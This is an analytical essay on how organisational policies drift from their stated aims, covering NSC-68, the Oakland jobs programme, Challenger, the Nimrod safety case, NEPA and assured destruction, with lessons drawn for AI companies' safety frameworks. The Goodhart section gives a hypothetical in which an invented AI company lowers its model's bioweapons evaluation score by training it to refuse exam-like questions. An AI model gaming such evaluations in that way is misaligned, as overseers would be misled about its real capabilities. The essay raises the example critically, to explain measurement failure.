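The Soviet atomic bomb matters most, but NSC 20/4 had allowed for one. It estimated that the Soviet Union would probably be capable of serious atomic attacks on the United States by 1955 at the latest. NSC-68 put the year of greatest danger at 1954. So although the first Soviet test came early, the date by which the United States expected to be exposed hardly moved. But NSC 20/4 did not consider the hydrogen bomb or work out the consequences of a Soviet atomic capability for American strategy. Those consequences led Nitze's group to ask for more conventional forces.

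The communist victory in China had surprised few people in Washington. Fordham (1997), in *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change*, quotes a July 1948 CIA evaluation warning that the Nationalist government could collapse "at any time". Acheson told the National Security Council in February 1949 that China was a lower priority.

The Korean War began eleven weeks after Truman received NSC-68, so it may justify the decision to approve and fund the report, but not what Nitze's group had already written in it.

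### Kennan's share of the responsibility

Other historians doubt that there was ever a precise doctrine to distort. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, argues that the "X" article was flawed in its reasoning as well as its wording. Kennan explained Soviet hostility purely by the dictatorship's needs at home, and he compared Soviet policy to "a fluid stream" that tries to fill "every nook and cranny". If that is right, there is little to negotiate about and Soviet policy will exploit any gap, so it follows naturally that it must be resisted "at every point". Trachtenberg thinks the Soviet Union had a legitimate fear of a strong and independent Germany, which a settlement could have addressed. He also grants that Kennan's universal language conflicted with his own thinking and that Kennan soon came to oppose simply building walls.

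Kennan had also supported some aggressive methods. NSC 20/4, which his staff largely wrote, recommended placing "the maximum strain on the Soviet structure of power" and encouraging the satellite countries to become independent. In May 1948 his staff had proposed "organized political warfare", including covert operations, which the National Security Council authorised the following month. NSC-68's call for secret support for revolts in Eastern Europe extended a policy Kennan had helped to start.

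It is also unclear how much containment ever guided decisions. Trachtenberg dates the basic policy to July 1945, when Secretary of State James Byrnes, without any doctrine from Kennan, accepted that the Soviet Union would dominate the areas its armies occupied and resolved to keep it out of the rest of Europe. In August 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that neither NSC 20/4 nor NSC-68 gave them clear objectives for a global war, according to *America's Cold Warrior*. Northern Virginia Community College's *Notes on NSC-68* reports that Kennan thought nobody should have drafted NSC-68, so he may have come to distrust such papers altogether.

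The vagueness of Kennan's public article only partly excuses Nitze. It helps to explain why journalists and members of Congress took containment to be a global military commitment. But Nitze had worked on Kennan's staff, and he understood Kennan's position and thought it was wrong. Fordham reports that in 1949 Kennan thought two or three Marine divisions could handle the military side of containment, while Nitze wanted a far larger programme. According to Wilson's biography, NSC-68 also gave Nitze a chance to revive proposals that had already failed, including a shift from Kennan's five centres of power to the whole globe. The ambiguity helped Nitze justify a change he would have wanted even if Kennan had written more clearly.

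### What the timing shows

Fordham found that officials mostly did not change their minds when new facts arrived, which is evidence against reading NSC-68 as a response to those facts. In July 1949 Truman presented his cabinet with a plan to cut the military budget from about $15 billion to $13 billion. He approved the cuts on 30 September, a week after he announced the Soviet atomic test. In October a State Department review found no sign that the bomb had changed Soviet foreign policy, and someone underlined that passage in red in Truman's copy.

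The people who wanted more spending had mostly reached that view before the shocks. In the 1980 exchange, Nitze dated his concern to the spring of 1949, when he planned jointly with European officials. They estimated that a force able to stop a Soviet attack at the Rhine would cost $45 billion, and he feared that Congress would provide only $1 billion in military aid. The estimate was a kind of evidence, and Nitze may well have learned something from it, but that was months before the Soviet test.

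Truman's advisers changed between the autumn and the spring. Edwin Nourse, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, had told the National Security Council that large deficits were "no less a risk than our diplomatic or military risks". He resigned in November, and Leon Keyserling, who favoured more spending, took over. Nitze replaced Kennan in January. On 26 March the under secretary of state, James Webb, showed Truman the report and, at the same meeting, asked him to move Frank Pace, who had proposed the cuts of 1949, out of the Bureau of the Budget. Truman agreed and made Pace secretary of the army.

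Fordham concludes that officials interpreted the same events differently, and that by April those who wanted to rearm had won. Some of his evidence is circumstantial. He cites nothing that proves Webb wanted Pace moved because of NSC-68, and he accepts that Nitze's allies did not engineer every change.

The effect of the Korean War is harder to establish. Fordham quotes Samuel Wells, who wrote in 1979 that without the war "no major increase in defense spending would have won administration approval". Fordham disagrees, citing White House activity before the invasion. Truman's staff were planning a presidential speech on NSC-68 for early June. At the end of May they dropped national health insurance and several other domestic proposals from their list of urgent legislation, which suggests they were making room for something expensive. On 16 June Averell Harriman joined the White House, where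 his duties included the "implementation" of NSC-68.

Truman therefore probably meant to ask Congress for some rearmament, but the evidence does not show that he would have asked for anything near Nitze's figure, or that Congress, which was inclined to cut further, would have agreed. On 23 May he told budget officials that the programme was "definitely not as large as some of the people seemed to think". A costed plan that he had approved before the invasion would settle the matter, but the Defense Department had not finished its estimates by then. Most plausibly, new advisers had persuaded Truman to reverse the cuts, and the war turned a moderate increase into a huge one.

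So the answer differs for different parts of NSC-68. The case for conventional forces reflected learning, because it responded to a change in the military situation that NSC 20/4 had not fully addressed. The relaxed view of cost looks more like drift, because its main evidence, the growth of the American economy during the Second World War, was already available in 1948. The claim that a defeat of free institutions anywhere was a defeat everywhere rested on no new evidence.

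American policy then moved away from NSC-68 in turn. Trachtenberg reads the report as a plan to build such overwhelming strength that the Soviet Union would have to retreat without a war, and notes that no administration carried it out. In January 1953 Nitze complained to Acheson that the United States was becoming "a sort of hedge-hog, unattractive to attack". Defense officials had repeatedly told him that their programme was never meant to produce the strength described in the council's papers. *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* (1998) describes the last paper in the NSC-68 series, also from January 1953, as a confused amalgam of both sides' positions. By the end of 1954 the government had settled for an essentially defensive strategy. Its aims looked more like Kennan's again, though the army was much larger, so a historian who stops in 1951 will see more distortion than one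 who continues to 1954.

### What carries over to AI companies

Safety frameworks also have ambiguous founding texts. The dispute over whether "if needed" in Karnofsky's primer allowed a company to keep going when its rivals did is much like the dispute over "counter-force". Nitze's example suggests asking whether people who adopt the convenient reading have misunderstood the text or just disagree with it. Clearer drafting prevents misunderstandings but does much less about disagreement.

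Personnel changes probably matter for a similar reason. A framework leaves so much to judgement that a new head of safety could change it as much as a formal amendment would.

A crisis can also help an existing plan win approval. Suppose a company loosens its framework after a competitor releases a stronger model. If the people behind the revision had been proposing it for a year, the release may explain why they succeeded, but it can't explain why they first proposed it. They could still have been right, as Nitze arguably was about conventional forces, so their earlier argument should be judged on the evidence they had then.

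NSC-68 is a poor guide to how commercial pressure changes AI safety frameworks. The American armed services stood to gain money and troops from NSC-68, so a bigger policy had strong institutional support once the budget ceiling had gone. An AI company pays for its own safeguards and loses sales when it delays a release, so commercial pressure is more likely to shrink a commitment than to expand it.

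Truman could also settle a dispute between the State and Defense departments for the whole country. Nobody has that authority over twelve companies, and each may worry that its competitors will not follow the same rule. But the companies could all accept a common rule, while nobody in Washington expected Stalin to agree to containment.

Secrecy also makes the records different. Lippmann could attack the "X" article within months, but the public could not read NSC-68 for twenty-five years. Historians now have minutes, rejected drafts and private memoranda that show why NSC-68 changed, and a military budget that shows in dollars how far policy moved each year. Anyone can compare two published versions of a safety framework the day the new one appears, but outsiders rarely have similar internal records or spending figures for an AI company.

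One famous case also cannot show how often doctrines drift. Historians study containment because it changed dramatically and the effects lasted for decades, and they have little reason to write about policies that officials carried out as written. Estimating how often doctrines drift would require a sample of policies chosen before anyone knew how they turned out.

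## Why do organisations profess a policy and do something else?

Paul Nitze and his colleagues argued openly for a change in American policy, but an organisation's practice can also move away from its policy when nobody has proposed a change. This can happen because the policy needs too many people's agreement, because staff gradually get used to exceptions, or because the policy exists mainly to satisfy outsiders. Researchers and investigators have documented all three, in a jobs programme in Oakland, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the loss of a British military aircraft.

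### Seventy approvals in Oakland

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency that paid for public works in poor areas, chose Oakland, California, for a program to reduce unemployment among black residents. It announced about $23 million for public works, which officials hoped would create about 3,000 jobs. The agency would pay for an aircraft hangar and a marine terminal, and a private company would lease space, expand and hire minority workers.

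In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) studied why the US Economic Development Administration's programme in Oakland produced so little. The money was available, local leaders supported the programme and there was little open conflict. Yet after several years it had achieved almost nothing, as O'Toole (2011) recounts in *The EDA in Oakland*.

The programme was certainly very late, but it is less certain that it failed. Miernyk (1977) reports in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy* that the EDA had spent more than $26 million on 53 projects in Oakland by the end of 1972. When the *New York Times* praised Pressman and Wildavsky's book, Oakland's mayor wrote in to protest that the marine terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40 per cent of them for minority workers. His figures came from the port itself.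 Miernyk could not settle the dispute because the regular employment statistics covered five counties together.

Pressman and Wildavsky thought the causes were "of a prosaic and everyday character". The projects had to stimulate growth, be financially sound and employ people who mostly lacked the skills for the work. Training was therefore essential, which brought in the Department of Labor as well. The EDA set up a task force of young staff to speed things up, but EDA officials in Washington apparently did not share its urgency.

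Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. If the agreements are independent and each has a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance that all 70 succeed is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49 per cent. If each has a 95 per cent chance, the figure falls to about 3 per cent, and even a programme that needs only fourteen agreements is more likely to fail than succeed. A programme can therefore fail even though every participant is very likely to agree.

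The calculation is correct but may not describe real programmes well. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the proof depends on the model's assumptions. If the model were right, the success of any federal programme would also be a paradox.

The assumption that the approvals are independent is especially doubtful. An official who has approved a loan for a building has a reason to approve the building too, and people are more willing to join a project that others have already joined. Officials can also negotiate several approvals as a package. If they combined the 70 into ten packages, each with a 95 per cent chance, the overall chance would rise from 3 to 60 per cent. They can also ask again after a refusal. If they could retry each of the 70 approvals once with the same odds, the chance of getting them all would be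 84 per cent.

But people who ask again usually have to offer something. The easiest way to win over a reluctant participant is to shrink the programme or change what it does, so persistence can save a policy while diluting it. If each of the 70 agreements removes 1 per cent of what remains of the original plan, about half the plan is left by the time everyone has agreed.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

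The delays in Oakland were obvious to everyone involved. Over several years, engineers and managers at NASA changed what counted as safe while believing that they were still applying the same standard.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of the solid rocket boosters, had failed and let hot gas escape. The night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer had objected to launching because of the cold forecast, but NASA managers went ahead. A presidential commission later described NASA managers who had broken internal rules and taken a known risk to keep to the schedule.

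The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from the same view. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she describes how she chose the launch as an example of organisational misconduct and looked for broken rules. In the thirteenth month of her research, she found that the three supposed violations she had picked for close study had all complied with NASA's rules.

One misunderstanding concerned NASA's term "launch constraint", which meant that an extra review was required before launch. A waiver was a signed document in which engineers recorded that review and allowed an exception. NASA managers placed a launch constraint on the boosters in 1985, after a flight with extensive O-ring damage, and then waived it before every remaining flight up to Challenger. The commissioners were furious because they thought a launch constraint was a ban on flying and that "waive" meant "ignore".

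Vaughan reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 on and found the same sequence repeating. Engineers found O-ring damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, concluded that the joint would still hold, and reclassified the damage as an "acceptable risk". The first such decision set a numerical standard, and the next successful flight turned that standard into a precedent. Over the years they accepted more and more damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to see departures from the expected standard as normal. Engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had themselves prepared the risk assessments that made the earlier damage acceptable.

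This was easier because Congress and the White House had cut the shuttle's budget while NASA was trying to launch more often. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that he had spent much more time on the parachutes that brought the used boosters down, because if they failed, the booster sank and was expensive to replace. In comparison, he said, "we were just eroding O-rings".

NASA also had several safety organisations and a four-level review before each flight, and none of them stopped this. Vaughan attributes the failure to structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides work and passes on information hides how serious a problem is, even if nobody is concealing it. At the lowest level of the review, engineers argued for a whole day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the charts had shrunk to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes, and the contradictory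 data had been left out. Outside safety inspectors visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers already considered it serious. As a result, nobody with the power to intervene saw the whole pattern of O-ring damage, although everyone knew the damage was occurring.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette because the agency took each safe return as a reason to fly again. Vaughan objects that engineering analysis had convinced people that flying was safe. Her objection answers the charge of recklessness, but not Feynman's point about the reasoning. Even careful engineers who follow every rule can approve a disastrous flight if they count each successful one as evidence that the damage is harmless.

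Vaughan's account probably explains the earlier decisions better than the last one, because on the final night engineers did recognise a danger and say so. She argues that the same pressures led people to treat the cold as one more acceptable anomaly, and that people at each of the three sites did not know what was happening at the other two. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had objected most strongly, complained to her, "You make us sound like puppets."

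Vaughan's explanation is still worth taking seriously, for two reasons. First, the commission called only seven of the fifteen working engineers who had joined the discussion that night, and all seven had opposed the launch, so its story of good engineers and bad managers rested on a biased sample. Second, misconduct by a few managers in 1986 would not explain why NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after what the publisher of the 2015 reissue of Vaughan's book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, calls a similar decision-making process.

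### Nimrod and the safety case

NASA's reviews influenced its decisions, even when the conclusions were wrong. In other organisations, official procedures have little connection with the work. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. If following those structures would interfere with the work, people keep them for outsiders to see but do the work another way, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Decoupling lasts because managers avoid close inspection and everyone assumes everyone else is acting in good faith.

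The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that organisations face conflicting demands, and can meet some with words and others with action. Announcing a policy can even make it easier to act against it, because the people who wanted the policy believe they have got it.

Britain's military safety cases are a well-documented example. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in particular conditions. Some AI companies have since adopted the idea. Safety cases spread through British industry after 1988, when an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* quotes Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, describing them as a way for an operator to demonstrate "to itself" that its activities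 are safe. Regulations extended the requirement for safety cases to military aircraft in September 2002. Their purpose was to find and deal with hazards before they caused a catastrophe.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of reconnaissance aircraft in service since 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot air duct in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

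The safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organisations divided the work. BAE Systems, a defence company whose predecessors had built the aircraft, carried out the first two phases. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser and signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The Ministry of Defence's own Nimrod team completed the third phase, rating the fire risk from the hot duct "tolerable".

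The finished safety case got basic facts about the aircraft wrong. It relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire later started, but that part had no such system. It assumed that the hot duct was in use only while the engines were starting, although crews used it routinely throughout flights. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet was having about 30 such leaks a year in 1988. The people who flew and maintained Nimrods could have corrected these errors, but BAE and the ministry had not involved them. Very few of them knew that the safety case existed, and it was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

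Haddon-Cave attributed this to a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People therefore treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed. Meanwhile, the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years. This fits Brunsson's theory well, since the demand for savings led to real reorganisation and the response to the demand for safety was a document.

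Incompetence could also explain these facts, and Haddon-Cave found plenty of it. But careless people should make mistakes in both directions, and the best-known errors in the Nimrod case all made the aircraft look safer than it was. This is only moderate evidence for decoupling, because investigators explaining a fire look for fire risks that someone missed. Haddon-Cave also found that BAE had deliberately hidden the number of unresolved hazards from the ministry, which goes beyond decoupling because decoupling doesn't require deception. BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

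Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when people use them properly (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017). He had recommended that the armed services and their regulator write the cases themselves instead of paying contractors, and give front-line crews and maintainers a major role. Each type of aircraft would have one short case for its whole life. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would start by looking for dangers instead of assuming safety. He also recommended that an independent authority oversee military airworthiness.

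The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, according to his 2013 speech in Judiciary UK's *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*, and it created the Military Aviation Authority. But the Authority's manual still calls the documents safety cases, and it acknowledges that they have too often stored evidence without connecting it to an argument. These problems were familiar before the Nimrod was lost. A former railway inspector had complained at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors chased "paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

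### How to tell the mechanisms apart

| | Too many approvals | Normalised deviance and structural secrecy | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the files contain | Pending agreements and scaled-down plans | A series of signed exceptions that gradually become larger | A complete policy document that working records rarely mention |
| What staff think | The policy is not in force yet | They are following the policy | The policy is a formality |
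| What makes the gap grow | More people who must agree | More exceptions without an accident | A stronger outside demand for the policy that conflicts with the work |
| What would help | Fewer approvals, or one person with authority over them | Comparison with the original standard, and full evidence for senior managers | A role for the people who do the work, and checks on practice as well as paperwork |

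Suppose Alder, the invented AI company, has promised a laboratory trial before each release to check whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If it releases a model while the trial is still awaiting approval from a laboratory, a lawyer and a budget holder, it has an approvals problem. If it ran the trial and the model exceeded the limit, but analysts accepted the result because the last four models had exceeded it slightly without causing harm, that is normalised deviance. If a polished trial report exists, but the release team set the date before anyone wrote it and never opened it, the company has decoupled its policy from its releases.

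Structural secrecy and decoupling are the hardest to tell apart from outside, since in both cases there is a lot of paperwork and executives don't know about the danger. It helps to check whether the procedure ever stops anything, as NASA's did. The agency delayed the Challenger launch three times and the previous shuttle launch seven times, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier obtained a two-month delay to another flight. By contrast, QinetiQ and the ministry signed off BAE's safety case for the Nimrod with a large share of the hazards unresolved, and the aircraft kept flying.

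The two mechanisms also predict different reactions to better information. If a two-page summary misled managers, they should change their decision when they see the full evidence. Under decoupling, managers will probably ignore a fuller report too, because nobody was using the reports to make decisions.

More than one mechanism can operate in the same organisation. Haddon-Cave thought that the Nimrod's fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had become normalised long before anyone wrote a safety case. The EDA had an approvals problem in Oakland, but Miernyk's account also suggests decoupling in the agency's national policy. Its strategy was to concentrate money on the places in the worst condition. Members of Congress wanted projects in their own districts, so after 1968 the agency gradually moved away from the strategy, but never formally abandoned it because that would have been unpopular.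 Requiring fewer approvals would have got the Oakland hangar built sooner, but would not have brought the EDA's spending back into line with its stated strategy.

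## Why do some policies harden into procedure, and when does revision go well?

In Oakland and in the Nimrod programme, people did less than the policy called for. Officials can also carry out every step of a policy after the steps have stopped serving its purpose. In a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, the sociologist Robert Merton called this the displacement of goals. Organisations teach officials to follow rules because the rules usually work, and the officials then keep following them when they don't.

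### Goodhart's law and the fear of blame

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. Economists had found stable statistical relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy, but these tended to break down when officials tried to use them for control.

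A measure is useful because it changes along with something harder to observe. Other things can usually change it too, but nobody has a reason to use them until the measure becomes a target. Suppose Alder, the invented AI company, rewards a team for lowering its model's score on the biological weapons exam. The team could spend months making the model less able to coach a novice, or an afternoon training it to refuse questions that look like exam questions. Both would lower the score, but after the refusal training, a low score would be little evidence that the model can't coach a novice. Scores can mislead even when nobody cheats. If Alder tests twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest score, that score is probably partly luck. Compute thresholds in AI law, which treat the computing power used in training as a stand-in for danger, have the same weakness.

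Goodhart's law explains why a measure fails, and *The Blame Game* (2011), by the political scientist Christopher Hood, gives one reason officials keep it afterwards. An official who uses judgement and gets it wrong is personally blamed, while one who followed the procedure can point to the procedure. The harm from too much procedure is spread across many people, who may never notice it.

Lawsuits strengthen this incentive. If an extra $200,000 study lowers an agency's chance of losing a $20 million lawsuit by two percentage points, it saves the agency a net $200,000 on average, even if nobody learns anything from it. An official who proposed skipping it would take a personal risk to save the cost of the study. A similar reluctance may explain the later complaint that one AI company's safety policy had become a "sacred cow".

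### The environmental impact statement

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires US federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The political scientist Lynton Caldwell proposed the idea while advising a Senate committee. In *The National Environmental Policy Act*, Caldwell (1976) recalled warning that agencies could ignore a mere declaration of policy "with impunity", and that even opponents could safely vote for one. He wanted an "action-forcing" measure that would make agencies take the act's environmental goals seriously in their planning. If they did, the statement would only need to be a summary.

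Congress weakened that link before the act passed. The Senate committee's draft required the responsible official to make a formal finding that other national policies justified any unavoidable harm. Senator Edmund Muskie did not trust agencies to judge themselves, and he negotiated a change from a "finding" to a "detailed statement", which other agencies would review and the public could read. Officials could now describe the harm without having to justify it. Dreyfus and Ingram (1976), in *The National Environmental Policy Act*, describe the effect as a shift from the official's own responsibility to outside pressure. Daniel Dreyfus had helped write the provision, so he knew the negotiations well but also had a stake in the original version.

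The courts took this further. In *Calvert Cliffs* (1971), Judge J. Skelly Wright ruled that courts probably could not overturn an agency's decision on its merits unless it was arbitrary or clearly gave the environment too little weight. But they had to overturn a decision if the agency had not considered the environment fully and in good faith. Wright meant this to protect the act's purpose. The Supreme Court later narrowed the duty, and in 1989 it held that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency could therefore lose in court over a gap in its document, but hardly ever because its project was a bad idea.

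The documents grew accordingly. Dreyfus and Ingram mention an early statement of eight typed pages for a road in Alaska and another of three pages for dredging in the Great Lakes. Both were too short to be much use. In November 1971 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, told agencies that each statement should be complete enough to stand on its own. Judges wanted a full record too, because many agencies had never written down the reasons for their decisions. By 1976 agencies were commonly producing several volumes. The Council on Environmental Quality (2019) found that drafts of statements completed between 2013 and 2017 had a median length of 403 pages and an average of 586, excluding appendices.

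Caldwell blamed the agencies, which he thought were burying bad projects under a "snow bank" of paper. He thought a very long statement usually meant a project of doubtful merit, and wrote that the act's drafters had expected agencies to overdo the procedure to avoid losing in court. Dreyfus and Ingram put more of the blame on the courts, the council's guidelines and environmental groups that used the statements to delay projects they had already failed to stop. Their explanation fits the later figures better, because if half of all drafts run to more than 400 pages, length can't be a sign of an unusually bad project.

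There is some evidence that the extra work helps agencies in court. R Street (2021), a think tank that favours limited government, reports that agencies which spend longer preparing their documents win more often. It also reports that the Forest Service, which prepares its documents quickly, is 1.4 times as likely as other agencies to be sued. This is only a correlation, and the Forest Service makes decisions about logging, which people would probably challenge however long the agency spent on its documents.

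The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives the official figures on delay, covering 1,903 statements. The median time from the formal notice that opens a review to the final statement fell from 3.5 years in 2013–2016 to 2.4 years in 2021–2024. A few reviews took more than 13 years. But full statements make up only about 1 per cent of reviews under the act, and the times include periods when an agency paused because a developer had run out of money or changed the plans. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends the act, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay to a project. The council's figures can't be used to test this claim because they don't record why reviews took so long.

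#### Did it stop or improve bad projects?

The reviews required by the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) did stop some projects. In January 1971 a federal judge, relying partly on NEPA, halted work on a barge canal across Florida, and Nixon cancelled the project days later. In 1992 James Watkins, the energy secretary, told Congress "thank God for NEPA", because the review had protected his department from pressure to choose the wrong technology for making tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, Serge Taylor found that environmental impact statements gave environmental specialists inside the agencies more influence, particularly when outside groups could back them up.

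Caldwell thought the benefits greatly outweighed the abuses. The best results may also go uncounted, because a project that an official quietly drops never produces a statement. Dreyfus and Ingram explain that the drafters expected officials to drop a proposal with an "environmental horror story" attached, because it would compete badly with other proposals for money.

As a way of changing agencies' priorities, NEPA's environmental impact statement hardened into procedure, but it served another recorded purpose, public disclosure, much better than most of the law's authors expected. Dreyfus and Ingram present NEPA as an exception to the rule that policies shrink in implementation.

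#### Attempts to shorten it

In 1978 the council issued rules intended to turn attention back to better decisions, including a normal limit of 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals. Agencies mostly ignored the limit, as the later median of 403 pages shows. In 2023 Congress put the same page limits into the act and added a two-year deadline (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Agencies can easily meet both targets without serving their purpose. They can move material into appendices, which the page limit leaves out, and do more of the work before the official starting point for the deadline. The median time fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.5 in 2021, before the deadline existed.

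Larger changes followed in 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the council to withdraw its regulations and issue nonbinding guidance, according to the Washington Examiner's *New bipartisan bill aimed at red tape crimping energy and infrastructure projects*. On 29 May the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need not study the effects of separate developments upstream or downstream of a project, the construction magazine ENR reported. In that case, a lower court had found an impact statement of about 3,600 pages for a Utah railway inadequate. The justices also told judges to defer much more to agencies about what a statement should cover.

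On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a law that Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, calls Washington's most consequential energy overhaul in years. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), opponents of a project now have 150 days to sue over a review, down from up to six years, and only people who raised the issue during the public comment period may sue. A court that finds a review flawed can send it back for correction, but the project may go ahead in the meantime. The article also cites a Breakthrough Institute study of appeals court cases, which found that agencies had won 71 per cent of the challenges to energy projects but that the litigation still delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. Defensive paperwork was therefore only partial protection, because it could help an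 agency win its case without preventing the delay.

Critics think the law removes the reason to do a review properly. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, argues for the environmental law group Earthjustice that nobody can enforce NEPA without meaningful court remedies. The lawyer Bookbinder (2026) agrees but doesn't much mind the 150-day limit, because people who have followed a review can decide quickly whether to sue. C2ES Action (2026), a climate group that supported the bill, acknowledged that objections from seventeen state attorneys general raised "hard questions", but expected the bill to cut electricity prices and emissions.

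Caldwell had warned in 1976 that a largely procedural act would be "manifestly contrary to congressional intent". Fifty years later, a bill in Congress would make NEPA officially procedural. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), the bill as introduced would define NEPA as a procedure for informing the public and officials, and state that it does not mandate any particular outcome. A summary of later amendments by the Democrats on the Senate ENR and EPW committees lists no change to that section. The reformers will probably get faster decisions, but they have not restored the link Caldwell wanted between the statement and the decision.

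### Assured destruction

In 1962, US secretary of defense Robert McNamara announced that in a nuclear war the United States would aim mainly at Soviet military forces and try to spare cities. The Air Force used this policy to justify buying more missiles, since every new Soviet missile was another target. McNamara then needed a way to refuse requests for nuclear weapons.

McNamara's analysts answered with "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy a fixed share of Soviet society. The share changed from year to year, and by the late 1960s it was between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked on these calculations, published the following estimates in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971).

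| Warheads delivered (one-megaton equivalents) | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |

Doubling the warheads from 400 to 800 would destroy only one more percentage point of Soviet industry, because the first 400 would already have hit the largest cities. This gave McNamara an argument against building more. He based the share of the Soviet Union that the force had to be able to destroy partly on these diminishing returns, and nobody had shown that Soviet leaders would be deterred by the loss of a quarter of their population but not by a tenth. The requirement worked fairly well as a budget rule. McNamara held the main land-based missile force at 1,000 Minutemen, although some Air Force commanders had wanted several times as many.

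The war plan followed different rules. Henry Rowen, who had worked for McNamara, later wrote that assured destruction was a way to decide how large a force was enough, and that McNamara's staff never proposed using the weapons that way. Throughout the 1960s, military planners kept assigning most weapons to airfields, missile sites and other military targets.

The public got a different impression, partly because McNamara called assured destruction "the very essence of the whole deterrence concept" in a 1967 speech. The strategist Donald Brennan, who opposed the idea, added the word "mutual" and pointed out that the initials spelled MAD. Americans then argued for years about whether a strategy of killing civilians was moral. When President Nixon ordered more limited attack options in 1974, many commentators thought the United States was returning to military targets, although its planners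 had never stopped aiming at them.

The term survived, but its meaning mutated from a limit on spending into a description of what the country would do in a war. It was also decoupled from the war plan. The political scientist Robert Jervis partly defended the public meaning, arguing that mutual destruction was a fact whatever the planners intended, because neither side could protect its cities in an all-out war. That is a good reason to keep the phrase as a description of the danger, but not to treat it as a guide to the targeting plan.

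Even the budget rule restrained the arsenal less than the missile count suggested. The number of American missiles stayed roughly level after 1967, but in the 1970s the armed services fitted many of them with several warheads each, and the number of strategic warheads roughly doubled. McNamara's Pentagon had supported multiple warheads, partly because they cost less than new missiles.

### The recombinant DNA guidelines

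In recombinant DNA research, scientists join DNA from different organisms and put it into a living cell, often the bacterium *E. coli*. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including some with genes from tumour viruses. They worried that an altered strain of *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, might escape and spread disease. A conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 replaced the pause with precautions that depended on the estimated risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines for the research it funded.

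The guidelines prohibited some experiments and sorted the rest by danger. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary careful laboratory, to P4, a sealed facility for the most dangerous microbes. Many experiments also required weakened bacteria. The assignments were largely guesses, since nobody had seen the research harm anyone. The scientists at Asilomar had said that later evidence might show that the dangers were smaller than they feared.

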